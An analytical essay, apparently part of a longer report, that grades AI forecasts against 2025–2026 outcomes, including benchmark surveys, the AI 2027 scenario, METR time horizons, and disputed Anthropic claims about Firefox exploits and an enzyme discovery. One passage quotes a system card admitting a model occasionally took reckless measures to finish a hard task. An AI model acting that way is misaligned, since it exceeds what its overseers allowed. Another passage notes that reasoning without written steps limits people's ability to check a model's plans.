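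The size of the panel's error is still uncertain. In its November update, which used a new set of tasks, METR estimated that models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed 50% of the time on work that takes a person about a week. If Astra's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by the same factor as GPT-5's or Mythos Preview's was, it is between seven and ten hours. If the gap is instead as wide as the much larger one METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original tasks, Astra's 80% horizon would be under four hours, close to the panel's forecast. A horizon of seven to ten hours would also mean that models had reached about eight hours, which the median superforecaster didn't expect until 2028 and the median expert didn't expect until 2030.

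### What the panel means by AGI

The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

Quoting 2050 alone overstates the experts' confidence, because that date assumes AGI will arrive this century, and they give a 20 per cent chance that it won't. The overall probability reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.8). Interpolating between the experts' dates puts that at about 2057. The overall probability of AGI by 2039 is about 20 per cent.

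The definition is also very demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that beat nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers but fell short of a very good psychotherapist wouldn't qualify. The economy could change a great deal before any system met this standard, so forecasters could give a median of 2050 and still expect large effects in the 2030s.

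Still, the definition can't explain the whole gap between the panel and the forecasters who expect the fastest progress. Lifland and his colleagues also use a demanding standard, an AI able to automate all white-collar work, and they put the chance of one before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The panel answered in spring 2026, before METR's November reports, but only an enormous revision would make the two forecasts agree.

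The panel has moved slowly in that direction. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. An 8 on this scale is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One upward revision is not a sign of bias, but if the panel keeps revising upwards, its members are reacting too little to news, and a reader could improve on their forecasts by raising them.

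### From benchmarks to real effects

Forecasters who were too low on benchmarks may also be too low on AI's effects, but only to the extent that those effects depend on what the benchmarks measure. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would reach a certain test score by the end of 2026, and it does. If she had thought AI was 30 per cent likely to take over a tenth of accountants' jobs by 2035 if it reached the score, and 10 per cent likely if it didn't, her forecast for accountants' jobs should now rise from 12 per cent to 30 per cent. If she had instead put those chances at 12 per cent and 10 per cent, the same result should hardly change her forecast.

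There are reasons to expect some link. An AI system can't do work that is beyond its abilities, and Anthropic's revenue, which depends on customers finding its models useful, grew much faster than the company had projected. But the same tournament participants who underestimated AI's results on tests overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, where success meant building equipment and cutting costs. Those cases may be a poor guide to AI, because most software doesn't need new factories.

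The panel has made forecasts about real-world effects, some of which can be checked soon. In the same survey as the programming forecast, it predicted, for the end of 2026 and later years, what share of recruits at the largest technology companies would have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected that share to stay near 7 per cent, about half its 2019 level, until 2040. But a correct forecast of low hiring wouldn't show that AI was the cause, and some panellists blamed the wider economy instead. A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about financial losses from cybercrime, where a correct forecast wouldn't show that AI was the cause either.

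Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 come closer to measuring AI's effect on the whole economy. They cover the share of people in rich countries who have a job or are looking for one, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. Forecasters answered before ChatGPT existed, so a large error on either question would be the first scored evidence that they had misjudged the economy as well as the benchmarks.

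## How accurate forecasters in the AI safety community have been

People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe usually expect faster progress than the participants in the 2022 tournament did. In a survey around the start of 2025, hundreds of them gave numerical forecasts on a shared set of questions about that year, and the results show how well they forecast.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

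AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its monthly AI newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI analysed their answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About 73 per cent said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 per cent expected them by 2040. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A few respondents were well-known forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who had judged GPT-5 to be on trend, came 14th.

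| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
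| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average, while assuming scores would not change would have been off by 30. That baseline is easy to beat when scores are rising, but a 10-point error after a year of rapid change is respectable.

The largest error, on Cybench, came partly from a failure to extrapolate. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents, some of whom described how hard the problems were without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that wins hacking contests attracts scrutiny. Those respondents may have been right about what the models could do but wrong about what companies would publish.

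Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld thought the test required understanding images, which models tended to struggle with. But a model can do much of the test without using a graphical interface. An update in July 2025, after the forecasts were made, also altered most of the tasks.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Many people expected scores to keep rising until they levelled off near 90 per cent, and Epoch AI found their reasoning sound and the result puzzling. OpenAI's later audit found faulty problems in the benchmark that could explain the result, since they probably limited honest scores to about 84 per cent.

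The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2 per cent to about 24. As a group, people who answered before the announcement guessed too low, and those who answered after it guessed somewhat too high. The later group also started from a baseline that was too high, because the 24 per cent came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, never measured more than about 19 per cent for o3. The RE-Bench forecast also benefited from some luck, since the highest score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have beaten it.

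A bad baseline also explains part of the large miss on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point and closed a good part of the gap. The rest of the miss came from underestimating how fast customers would start paying, as revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

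Respondents made the opposite mistake about public concern. A few expected job losses and worries about safety to push the share above 5 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number such as 1 or 2 per cent, so this result is weaker evidence of their view of the world than the revenue result.

### Three questions about risk

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously. All three ratings went up. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

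The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these three probabilities would expect to score 0.23, so it is hard to tell skill from ignorance with these questions. Changing one answer from 30 per cent to 45 would have improved the score to 0.20. The outcomes were also related, since one company decided them all and they depended on the same few models.

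The reasons behind the 30 per cent are more informative than the score. Many respondents concentrated on whether a model could invent a truly new biological threat. They argued that it would struggle to, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also covered a model that gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training. That condition was easier to meet, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met it.

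When a company judges whether it has met its own threshold, the date it reports also depends on its willingness to say so. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The same week, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

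### Whether timelines predict accuracy

Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. The true value fell within 81 per cent of these ranges for the five benchmarks, but only 65 per cent for revenue and public concern together, and 58 per cent for revenue alone. Respondents were therefore reasonably well calibrated about benchmark scores but overconfident about revenue and public concern. The evidence is weaker than it might seem from several hundred ranges, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range.

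People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap that size would arise by chance about 39 per cent of the time.

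This comparison covers a narrow range of opinion. Ninety per cent of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so most of the "later" group would count as expecting fast progress anywhere else. The survey can't show how accurate someone who expects such machines in 2070 would have been.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027. Its authors said it was faster than their median forecasts, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't by itself refute those forecasts.

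In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. They expressed each numerical result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario's leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so the pace was roughly a third.

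Averaging the predictions by category gave figures between 58 and 66 per cent, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on roughly 65. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They reasonably preferred the category averages, even though these made their own scenario look worse, because computing power is not what they are mainly unsure about.

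When a quantity grows exponentially, measuring the pace of progress can make a large error in the quantity itself look small. A chart published with the scenario showed the 80% time horizon reaching about four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks, about a ninth of that. Yet the grading, which adjusts for METR's newer tasks, puts progress at 0.66 times the pace shown in the chart.

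The forecasters say that their chart contained an error, and that progress matched a typical fast run of their original model at a pace of 1.04. That figure measures how accurate the model was, while the figure based on the chart measures how accurate the forecast readers saw was. Both are useful, but a forecaster's public record has to be based on the forecast she published.

The scenario's other predictions had mixed results. SWE-bench Verified scores reached 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, below the predicted 85, while OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The authors graded most of the scenario's descriptions as correct, including that AI agents would impress in chosen examples but often fail in practice. They admit that one passage they marked as accurate described things that were already true when they wrote it. The scenario put the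 leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors judged the real lead to be two months at most.

If AI progressed at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August 2026 Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75 per cent, which would move that period to between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

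The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 allow a partial check against the latest evidence.

| AI 2027 for the end of 2026 | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue: $55 billion | Anthropic reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July |
| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | Total AI progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI, which Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of the scenario |
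| 80% time horizon: about three working weeks | Perhaps 7 to 10 hours |

METR's new tasks suggest a time horizon of one working week at 50 per cent success, and the figure in the last row is a rough conversion from that. If that figure is about right, the scenario is about four doublings too high, which is more than a year of progress at METR's latest rate. Twelve months earlier, the same model had looked on schedule. Its curve steepens over time, so the early part barely differs from ordinary exponential growth, and a match there was weak evidence for the later part. Measured by the workplace records that Naam uses, real progress is even further behind the scenario.

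The second row relies on one estimate with a wide range, and Lifland and colleagues made the comparison themselves. The scenario looks too slow if judged only by revenue and research speed, and far too fast if judged only by time horizons.

These forecasters' timelines grew longer during 2025 and shorter in early 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they accepted a speed-up well above what their most aggressive model had predicted, which suggests that their August ranges were too narrow.

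### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

In late 2025 a METR employee informally asked colleagues how long the best 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average chance of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. These answers imply a median of a little over 20 hours. The record at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, so one reader thought the forecast was far above trend. From there, doubling every seven months would have led to about 10 hours, and doubling every four months to about 27 hours.

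If the working week Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra counts, the answer to both questions is yes and the Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent to both. But the staff had also put the chance of a usable result at only about 60 per cent, because METR was running out of long tasks. The last result on the task suite METR used for most of 2026 was about 16 hours, right at the lower threshold. A strict judge might throw out both questions.

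Even a good forecaster like Cotra can miss in both directions. In March 2026, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like METR's. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is well above 24 hours and well below 100. Measured horizons are so uncertain that her later guess may yet prove right, but it resembles the overcorrection on FrontierMath after o3. Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting in the same way to METR's report on Anthropic.

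In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had underestimated AI time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks they are about 20 times as long and that more than 100 times is plausible. He also estimated that horizons on random tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and saw no sign that this gap was growing rapidly. Naam disputes this in a later analysis.

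GPT-6 Astra was also ahead of a forecast of how well models would reason without writing out their steps. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what a model is planning. Think Fast measured the difficulty of the tasks models can do when they have to answer immediately, based on how long those tasks take people. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would be 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

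Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. Even the bottom of the range exceeds the figure forecast for 2028, more than a year early.

The size of the jump is much less certain. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers had too few tasks that it failed. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which cut the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave about 9 minutes. All three estimates are above 7 minutes, but the horizon on individual benchmarks that gave a usable figure ranged from 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to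 more than two hours for spotting sabotage.

These examples can't show how often the community underestimates AI, because people are more likely to write about a forecast after it fails. Bold predictions also attract more attention. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 (mostly false) and one that gave a 60 per cent chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems that year (false). A survey avoids this problem because it fixes the questions in advance and counts every respondent. In January, the AI Futures Project invited forecasts for the 2026 edition, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Final scores will be available only after the year ends.

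### What scoring long-run risk would take

None of these results shows whether the respondents' estimates of catastrophe are accurate. If human-level machines cause human extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If they arrive and all goes well, that outcome will barely distinguish a person who put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent from one who put it at 1 per cent. The first gave the good outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second gave it 99 per cent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

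Measuring a forecaster's calibration requires many separate events. If events that a forecaster calls 10 per cent likely actually happen 20 per cent of the time, it takes about 70 independent questions to have a four in five chance of noticing. Human-level AI will arrive only once, so calibration can't be measured on that question alone. Accuracy on short-run questions is not yet a substitute, because in the 2022 tournament it had almost no relationship with people's estimates of long-run risk.

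Forecasts of nearer events can help in judging accuracy if they include a date, a definition and a probability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier even within that community. Christiano gave a date but no probability. If he meant 10 per cent, six months without either event would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

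The AI Futures Project's forecast of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 is easier to score. If no such AI exists by then, a forecaster who said 65 per cent will get a Brier score of 0.42, and one who said 35 per cent will get 0.12. Scoring several members of the community on that question would add little to scoring one, because they share evidence and read one another's drafts. In her November post, for example, Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments.

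A useful record would have to come from smaller harms that happen more often, such as break-ins by AI agents or serious accidents traced to an AI system. If AI Digest asked about these every year in the same words, with an outside judge, it could collect dozens of answers within a decade. Even then, somebody who forecasts accidents well might misjudge an unprecedented catastrophe.

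## Whether AI forecasts rest on hype

Until there are outcomes to score, readers can judge a long-run forecast only by its evidence and reasoning, and some critics think both are poor. They say forecasters treat a company's announcements as findings, although the company is trying to attract customers and investors. They also say forecasters repeat favourable results without asking how the test worked, and ignore unfavourable ones. In the critics' view, forecasters make the same mistake because they read the same sources and one another's drafts, and their agreement then looks like a consensus.

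Grba (2025) makes a more academic version of the charge in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and he blames vague theoretical assumptions as well as opportunism. This version is harder to answer because it doesn't require anybody to be dishonest. If nobody can say exactly what a test of reasoning measures, people can sincerely call a high score a breakthrough.

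If the critics are right, widely repeated results should look less impressive when someone checks how the company got them, and the forecasts should turn out too high.

### The Firefox figures

One result that did look weaker on closer inspection concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners. Anthropic had tested whether the model could turn known faults in the web browser Firefox into working attacks. It succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts, compared with under 1 per cent for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. From those figures alone, a reader could conclude that Mythos Preview could exploit most browser faults it was shown.

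The test was narrower than that. According to *Firefox 147*, an outside summary, the model worked on the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without the browser's other defences, and had five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, reports 181 working attacks and 29 partial successes. The working attacks were 72.4 per cent of the 250 attempts, or 84 per cent with the partial successes included.

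Nearly all the successful attempts used the same two faults. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, full successes fell to 4.4 per cent, which would be 11 of 250 attempts. The 4.4 per cent figure comes from *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The 72 per cent was therefore a far better measure of success with those two faults than with browser faults in general. Similarly, Astra's solve rate on the Erdős problems was a better measure of the list than of any single attempt.

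The next version of Firefox had also fixed all the faults, so the fixes might have been in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that tests using known faults have this weakness, and give it as a reason for moving on to undiscovered ones.

But quoting only the fall from 72 to 4.4 per cent is selective too. When partial successes are included, removing the two faults hardly changed Mythos Preview's rate, which went from 84.0 to 85.2 per cent. Opus 4.6 scored 7.6 per cent on the same reduced test. A partial success is far short of a working attack, but the gap between the models is large with or without the two faults. The test is good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessor at this kind of work, but poor evidence of how often the model would succeed against a randomly chosen fault or a browser with all its defences in place.

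Anthropic disclosed both figures. *Section 3* gives the lower one a page after the 72 per cent, and anyone who repeated only the higher figure had not read far enough.

Outsiders have confirmed that Mythos Preview can find software faults, whereas the 72 per cent concerned exploiting them. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the browser's developers recall that a few months earlier, AI-written security reports were mostly plausible rubbish that volunteers had to spend time disproving. Then the reports suddenly became very good. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mythos Preview found 271 faults, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier version of Firefox. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the official advisory credited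 Claude in only three entries. One entry can cover many faults, so the numbers may be compatible, but the advisory alone doesn't establish the larger one. Mozilla's account is still useful evidence because its own engineers had to deal with the reports.

### The enzyme announcement

The second case is harder to settle. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

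About 950 AI agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a string of short repeated sequences next to one of these genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

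Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years and had noticed the repeats more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published its work, but it had used Claude for many tasks and had shown it drafts describing the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, quotes another biologist who had discussed these systems with Mestre for years. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

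Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic took his work, and he says he couldn't prove it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes as a starting point and haven't described their exact instructions to them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's unpublished work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was already known and claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

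For forecasting, whether Claude worked unaided matters more than who deserves the credit. If it did, finding something that specialists had found but not published is a fair test, much like the unpublished problems in First Proof. The result means much less if the answer was in Claude's training data or an expert guided Claude to it. Anthropic would probably have made a similar announcement in all three cases, so the announcement hardly helps to tell them apart. The agents' instructions and logs would help a great deal, as would rerunning the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group noticed the repeats.

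Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" when he described it to the UN Security Council. The finding is reasonable evidence that AI agents can help experts who know what to look for search enormous datasets, but weak evidence that the agents can do biology without those experts.

### What companies gain by boasting and by confessing

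Anthropic had good reason to want such news, because it was heading for a stock market flotation at a value of up to $2 trillion, according to the Irish Times. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the enzyme announcement, before anyone had shown that the system could edit a gene.

Even a refusal to sell a model can work as advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic may have been right to restrict the model, but that the decision had "elements of a publicity stunt". It notes that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, because people might use it to produce disinformation. A company would call its model too dangerous to release if it believed that, but it might also do so just to get attention, so the claim is weak evidence about the model until someone outside the company has used it.

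Defenders of the companies reply that the companies also publish damaging findings. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which Anthropic admits that the model occasionally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and calls this "quite concerning". The reply is weaker when the admission is about danger, because calling a model dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

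Admissions that models fail are more convincing, and the 4.4 per cent figure is one. Mythos Preview also failed to find new ways to attack a properly configured, up-to-date system in outside testing (see *Section 3*). In a post on Anthropic's website, Luebbert reports that her team asked several research agents, including Claude, to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent with a tool her team had built, so she had a solution to promote. OpenAI published the monthly success rates that Naam used to argue against the fast forecasts.

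Forecasters also rely on independent measurements more than the critics acknowledge, including METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR has shown that it will reject a company's argument. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, evaluators who had seen non-public material still found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Lifland and colleagues did not use the Firefox test or the enzyme as main inputs to their November forecasts.

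Several of those inputs came from Anthropic, though, and even METR's estimate of the acceleration relies on the company's private data. The critics are therefore right that these forecasts depend heavily on one company's records about itself, although they are mostly wrong that the forecasts rest on press releases.

### Reading the same sources

Several forecasters who use the same data give less information than their number suggests. If n forecasts are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, then their average is worth as much as the average of

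n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 1.9. Recruiting another thousand of the same kind would never bring it above 2.

The formula also applies to sceptical articles. Ten articles that dismiss AI progress because of the same disappointing product and the same interview with one critic provide little more evidence than one.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that forecasters are copying each other. Many moved their dates forward in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, but careful people working independently might have done the same if the evidence was good. The members of the AI Futures Project also don't agree especially closely. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart, even though they had worked on the same model.

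Herding is easier to detect in forecasters' errors than in their opinions. Forecasters who rely on one another's views tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and the outcomes then fall outside most of those ranges on the same side. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' ranges were too narrow for revenue but not for benchmarks. That fits a shared mistake about revenue, but the critics describe forecasts that are too high, and the median revenue forecast was barely half the outcome.

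### Whether the forecasts were too high

People who believed everything AI companies said should have overestimated most outcomes. The respondents to the AI Digest survey are a fair sample of the people critics accuse of believing the hype. Their median forecast was too low on five of the seven questions about 2025, though only slightly on two of those. If hype made such forecasts too high four times in five, five or more of the seven would be too low in about one survey in 200. That figure assumes the outcomes were independent, which they weren't, so the true odds are less extreme, but the result still counts against the claim that these forecasts rest on hype.

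A critic could answer that benchmark scores are part of the hype, so a forecaster who underestimated the scores may still have overestimated what the models can do. For instance, R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) shows Mythos Preview ahead of the best listed competitor on 17 of 18 comparisons, but every figure came from Anthropic, the model's developer. The objection is fair for tests that companies run themselves, but it applies less to revenue, because customers decide what to pay.

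The clearest overestimates concern ordinary work. Experts expected AI to save programmers a lot of time in METR's 2025 trial, but it slowed them down. The time horizon that the AI 2027 scenario forecast for the end of 2026 was probably far too long, and benchmark extrapolations greatly exceeded the horizons that Naam calculated from company records.

Such errors can have causes other than hype. Naam attributes them to the tidiness of benchmark tasks, which can mislead even a forecaster who distrusts press releases. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of credulity. He says that many of their predictions were "stunningly accurate", and that they had to build their models before any records of real work existed.

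Hype explains more when the forecaster has something to sell. Brooks collected executives' predicted dates for driverless cars, which were much too early, as was Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The record therefore supports a narrower charge than the claim that AI forecasts rest on hype. Forecasters in the AI safety community have tended to underestimate test scores and revenue and overestimate AI's performance in real jobs, so discounting all their forecasts for hype would improve some and make others worse.

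### Mistaking a pause for a halt

Sceptics often make the opposite error of treating a weakness in today's models as a permanent limit. Anthropic itself wrote in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing software faults than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but within a month it proved a poor guide to the next model, Mythos Preview. The Erdős proof in May similarly undercut critics' claim that language models could only rearrange what they had read.

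Sceptics' failed predictions are easy to collect, but a collection of them can't show how often sceptics are wrong. Brooks's doubts about home robots, for example, have held up well since 2018. A claim that AI can't do something is most useful when it specifies a task and a date, because others can then count how many of these claims turn out to be right.

When GPT-5 disappointed them, some people quickly concluded from that one product that AI progress had stopped. Even a steady trend will produce some disappointing results, because measurements are noisy. Suppose that true time horizons double from each release to the next, and that the error in each measurement has a standard deviation of one doubling. About 24 per cent of new models will then appear no better than the one before, and another 24 per cent will appear to have improved at least fourfold, which enthusiasts may take for an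 acceleration. In a series of seven releases, the chance that at least one appears no better than its predecessor is over 80 per cent.

If progress had stopped, a new model would measure no better than the last one half the time. One such result is therefore only about twice as probable after a halt as on a steady trend, and it should raise a 10 per cent estimate of the chance of a halt to 19 per cent. If, four releases later, the latest model still measures no better than the first, that is over 200 times as probable after a halt, and the original 10 per cent should rise to 96 per cent. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is weak evidence of a halt because it concerns a single release and came from users' complaints instead of a measurement.

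### Checks for both sides

The easiest check is to ask who chose the evidence. Anthropic chose which discovery to announce. The critics who quote the fall to 4.4 per cent leave out the 85.2 per cent figure. Naam used the 80 per cent standard, which shows much less progress at OpenAI than the 50 per cent standard does. None of these choices is dishonest, but a reader who sees only the selected evidence will change their view too much.

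The number of attempts behind a result matters just as much. Carlini and colleagues set a good example in reporting a fault that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they add that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because it took a thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, to find that fault and several dozen others. A sceptic who posts a chatbot's ridiculous answer should likewise say how many questions it took to get it, and which model and setting were used.

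Someone other than the person making a claim also has to verify it. When Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview's findings in April, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential faults, so it couldn't safely publish the rest. Instead, it published digital fingerprints of some findings so that readers can later confirm it had them at the time. It also paid security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. That is better than no check, though Anthropic chose and paid the reviewers. Claims that a model failed need outside checks too, since it may have failed because somebody set up the test badly.

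The last check is whether anyone predicted the result beforehand. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post from December 2025, predicts a crash far larger than the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about AI.) Such a prediction is testable if it specifies a share index, a percentage fall and a date. Without those details, a company going public at $2 trillion can't count against the prediction, because a bubble would also produce high valuations shortly before it burst. "Powerful AI is coming soon" is also too vague to test.

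The Firefox test would be a good place for the two sides to try this. Anthropic still uses it, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better on it than Claude Opus 5. Before the next model comes out, an enthusiast and a sceptic could each write down the rate of full success they expect with the two easy faults removed. If one writes 60 per cent and the other 10, the result will probably be much closer to one forecast than to the other.
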